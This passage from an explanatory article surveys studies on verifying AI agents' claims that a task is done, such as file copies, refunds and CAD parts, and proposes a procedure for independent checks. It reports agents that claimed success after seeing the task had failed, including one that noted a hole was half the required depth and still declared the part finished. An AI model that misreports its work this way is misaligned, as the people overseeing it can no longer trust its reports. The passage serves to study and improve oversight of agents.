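The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because those readings set the standard for the other four.

The agents reported completion in 21 of the 23 failures but in only 24 of the 33 successes. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80, so a run was slightly less likely to have succeeded if the agent reported completion. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out these reports being strong evidence of success.

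Nor had the agents simply forgotten to look. They had read something back before 20 of the 21 false reports:

| What happened before the false report | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent saw that nothing had arrived and reported completion anyway | 6 |
| It took the acceptance of the transfer job as proof of arrival | 5 |
| The copy did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| It read the total size of the folder instead of the size of the file | 4 |
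| It read nothing back | 1 |

If an evidence grade recorded only whether the agent did a read-back, 20 of these runs would have received credit for one. The grade has to depend on which record the agent read, and the verifier has to check what that record contained.

Checking whether calls returned errors missed many failures because a call can succeed without achieving anything. Some models gave the target site's ordinary name when the service needed its internal identifier. The service accepted the request and returned no error, but never copied the file.

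The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, made the opposite error from Advani's judges. It approved none of the failed copies, but it also approved only 13 of the 33 successful ones and none of the 56 deletions. Its verdict on 44 of the deletions was "NotDetermined", which may often have been right, since a transcript can end before the last site has removed the file. But a shop whose judge never approved anything would have to check every refund another way.

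Checking the state once was nearly perfect for copying but poor for deletion, where it missed 9 of the 16 failures. A likely reason is that a file's path can disappear while the data remains at one of the sites. A single check can also come too early, as when a bank later returns a refund.

### What happened when the verdict was binding

In a further set of runs, Orzechowski and colleagues accepted an agent's claim only after the outside program had found that the condition was met. If the first attempt missed the deadline, the system used the evidence to choose a remedy. It reran the agent with the right identifier if the agent had used the wrong one, and waited if the request was correct but the service was slow.

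Of 112 copying runs, half with the added delay, the system accepted 109 and ended 3 as unverified. It also accepted all 50 deletions. Later readings contradicted none of these verdicts, and for copying the 95% upper bound on the contradiction rate is 3.4%. However, the later readings tested the same condition as the earlier ones, so a file of the right size with corrupted contents would have passed both times.

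Many of the accepted runs succeeded only on a later attempt. The first attempt failed in 29 of the 56 ordinary copying runs and missed the deadline in every delayed run. The program kept the original verdict of "Violated" in the record even when a later attempt succeeded. Anyone calibrating an agent's grades should do the same, because a repair made after the report doesn't show whether the report was right.

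The procedure raised spending on the model by 5% to 17% for the two models with itemized bills. This excludes the cost of the storage service, which handled about 32 read requests for each copying run without a delay.

The researchers also told the agents what the condition was and instructed them to keep checking until the deadline. Failures fell from 23 of 56 runs to 8. The agents still reported 6 of those 8 as complete, so clear instructions reduced failures much more than they improved the reporting of the failures that remained. A shop could sensibly give its agent the test for a successful refund and also run that test itself.

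### Checks that agents run themselves

An outside program isn't always available, and agents often test their own work anyway. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how useful those tests are. They ran ten models three times on 89 command-line tasks. Judge models found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and applied the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was correct before the agent began checking it.

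The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of these cases. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A check that showed no error was much weaker evidence that the solution was right. The likelihood ratios in this table follow from the published rates.

| Model | Solutions correct before the check | Correct, if the check found no error | Likelihood ratio of a passed check |
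|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 67% | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 63% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 52% | 2.3 |

The weakest model's passed checks had the highest ratio. Its mistakes may have been cruder and easier to catch, while the stronger models' remaining mistakes were ones their own tests didn't cover.

Checking still improved the work. The agents repaired about half of the errors they found, and the average share of correct solutions rose from 32% at the first complete version to 57% at the end of the run. The figures in the table cover only the first round of checks, so they don't show how often the agents' final reports were right.

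The weakness is partly due to what counts as a check. Luo and colleagues included narrow checks, such as confirming that a file exists. A better check in their study came from an agent that had written a script to wait for a database to start. The agent tried the script on an address that included a port number and found that the script had mistaken part of the address for the database's name. An agent that ran either kind of check could truthfully report that it had tested its work, so a report needs to name the test.

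*Done Is Not Correct* tested four models that designed mechanical parts by writing code. When they did this in one attempt without measurements, 64% of the parts they declared finished were correct. The share rose to 96% when a program measured each version of the part and returned its dimensions, and an agent could not finish until it had seen the measurements of its final version. The program did not give the agent the target values or a pass/fail result, so the agent had to compare the measurements with the request itself.

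*Done Is Not Correct* also tested whether the measurements alone were responsible. Agents in a third condition received the same feedback but could declare a part finished in the same message as new, unmeasured code. Only 68% of their claims were correct. The researchers ran this condition three months later for two of the models, so other changes may have contributed, but the gap is large. This result suggests that a check should stop counting toward the grade as soon as the agent changes what was checked.

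The passed checks were probably much stronger here because the measurements covered almost everything in the request. Terminal agents had to invent their own tests and could leave out the property that was wrong. A self-run check therefore deserves a higher grade if the agent ran it after its last change, it tests the condition the user asked for, and a failure would have produced a visibly different result. A refund check meets this standard if it reads back the right refund number, amount and status, but not if it only shows that the customer has some refund on file.

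An agent can meet the standard and still not heed the result. One agent designed a sleeve with a hole that should have run through all 30 millimeters, but the program reported that the hole was 15 millimeters deep. In its closing message, the agent mentioned that the hole was half the required length, then declared the part finished with a confidence of 0.60.

Measurement also made stated confidence more useful for some models, raising its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Teams that use agents might therefore get better confidence reports by asking for them only after the read-back.

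### How partial and delayed effects mislead a check

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways a tool's reply can differ from what the tool actually did.

| Problem | Example | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after sending | The refund goes through, but the reply never arrives | The agent sends it again |
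| Delayed visibility | The refund exists, but the lookup reads an older copy of the data | The agent concludes that it failed |
| Partial success | The service creates a refund record with no amount | The agent sees the record and reports success |
| Conflicting change | A colleague edits the order while the agent is working | The agent acts on an order that has changed |

The researchers placed a small program between the agent and its tools. After an unclear result, the program waits briefly and then tests whether the full condition for success holds. The test returns true, false or unknown, and the program repeats the action only if the result is false. Testing the full condition helps catch partial success, because checking only that a record exists would accept a refund with no amount.

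The program was tested in a simulation with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two office tasks. At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried after errors repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the program, both figures fell to 20%.

The remaining repeats show that even a careful check can be wrong. A check that reads outdated data may return "false" for an action that worked. Each request also carried an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize and ignore repeats. But the key was partly based on the time, so a retry in the next time period would look like a new request. A shop can avoid this by using the customer's refund request number as the key.

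In a separate comparison, agents succeeded 80% of the time when they checked and never retried, 72% when they checked before retrying, and 58% when they retried without checking. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check. A shop should also count double payments separately from failures, because Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues recorded some runs as successful even though the agent had repeated an action.

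### A procedure for the verifier

Suppose the shop's agent reports that a refund is recorded, with evidence level 3 (record read back) and a belief of "very likely". These trials suggest the following procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Confirm that the cited evidence exists.** A program applies the test for level 3 to a log that the agent can't alter, and lowers the evidence grade if the test fails. It also confirms that the lookup came after the agent's last change and reads what the lookup returned. This step is cheap enough to run on every report.

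2. **Read the state independently.** The shop looks up the refund itself and tests a condition that it fixed before the agent began. Whoever does this should not rely on the agent's account and should not change anything. A second system called *VeriCUA* enforces the latter by instructing its inspecting agent not to complete or repair the task. The shop can reserve this step for reports where the likely loss exceeds the cost of checking, plus a random sample of the rest.

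3. **Wait where effects are delayed.** A status of "pending" shortly after the request is no reason to send another refund. The shop should look again at intervals until the promised date, and record late payment as a failure to pay on time even if the money arrives the next day.

4. **Keep "could not determine" separate from failure.** Counting refunds that the shop couldn't look up as failures would make the agent look worse than it is, while leaving them out could make it look better, since refunds that are hard to look up may also be the ones that went wrong. The shop can report both limits. If 140 of 200 "very likely" refunds succeeded, 50 failed and 10 remain unknown, the success rate is between 70% and 75%.

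5. **Record the outcome beside the original grade.** The entry should show what the agent reported before anyone corrected the refund, and whether the shop checked it at random or because something looked wrong. The random checks can then update the meaning of "very likely".

The shop should also keep the raw readings, because its own test may turn out to be faulty and it couldn't correct records that contained only "passed". *Done Is Not Correct* tightened its tests after an engineering review and applied them again to 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. One newly found mistake was a plate whose holes didn't go all the way through.

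### Tasks without a checkable condition

This kind of check works for refunds and file transfers but may not work for much of what people ask agents to do, because no database contains the right answer to a request for a persuasive letter or a sensible marketing plan. Orzechowski and colleagues found that a model turned all 112 of their requests into the correct conditions, but those requests followed two fixed templates.

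A program can often check parts of such tasks. It can confirm that the agent saved the letter, addressed it to the right person and kept it under the word limit. It can also count how many source files the agent opened, as OverclaimBench did. An evidence grade can report these checks accurately, but it is not a verdict on the letter's quality. The general checker in StateAct did roughly this kind of checking, and its approvals were misleading only when someone took them to mean that the content was right.

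Ambiguous requests account for some of the difficulty of checking a claimed success. In *Done Is Not Correct*, a mechanical engineer and the automatic grader disagreed about 14 of 81 parts, and 10 of those disagreements concerned one bracket whose description allowed two readings of its depth. An agent that states which reading it chose gives the user something specific to confirm, which a lower confidence grade alone would not do.

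For the rest, a belief grade can help a person decide what to review first. The shop could ask an employee to rate a random sample of letters without seeing the agent's grades, then count how many the employee would have sent unchanged. The grade would then predict that employee's approval, which is a less objective outcome than money in a bank account but may be what the shop cares about. Having two people rate some of the same letters would show how much the standard depends on the reader. If nobody judges the results, the shop can't find out what "very likely" means and should treat the grade as an unverified opinion.
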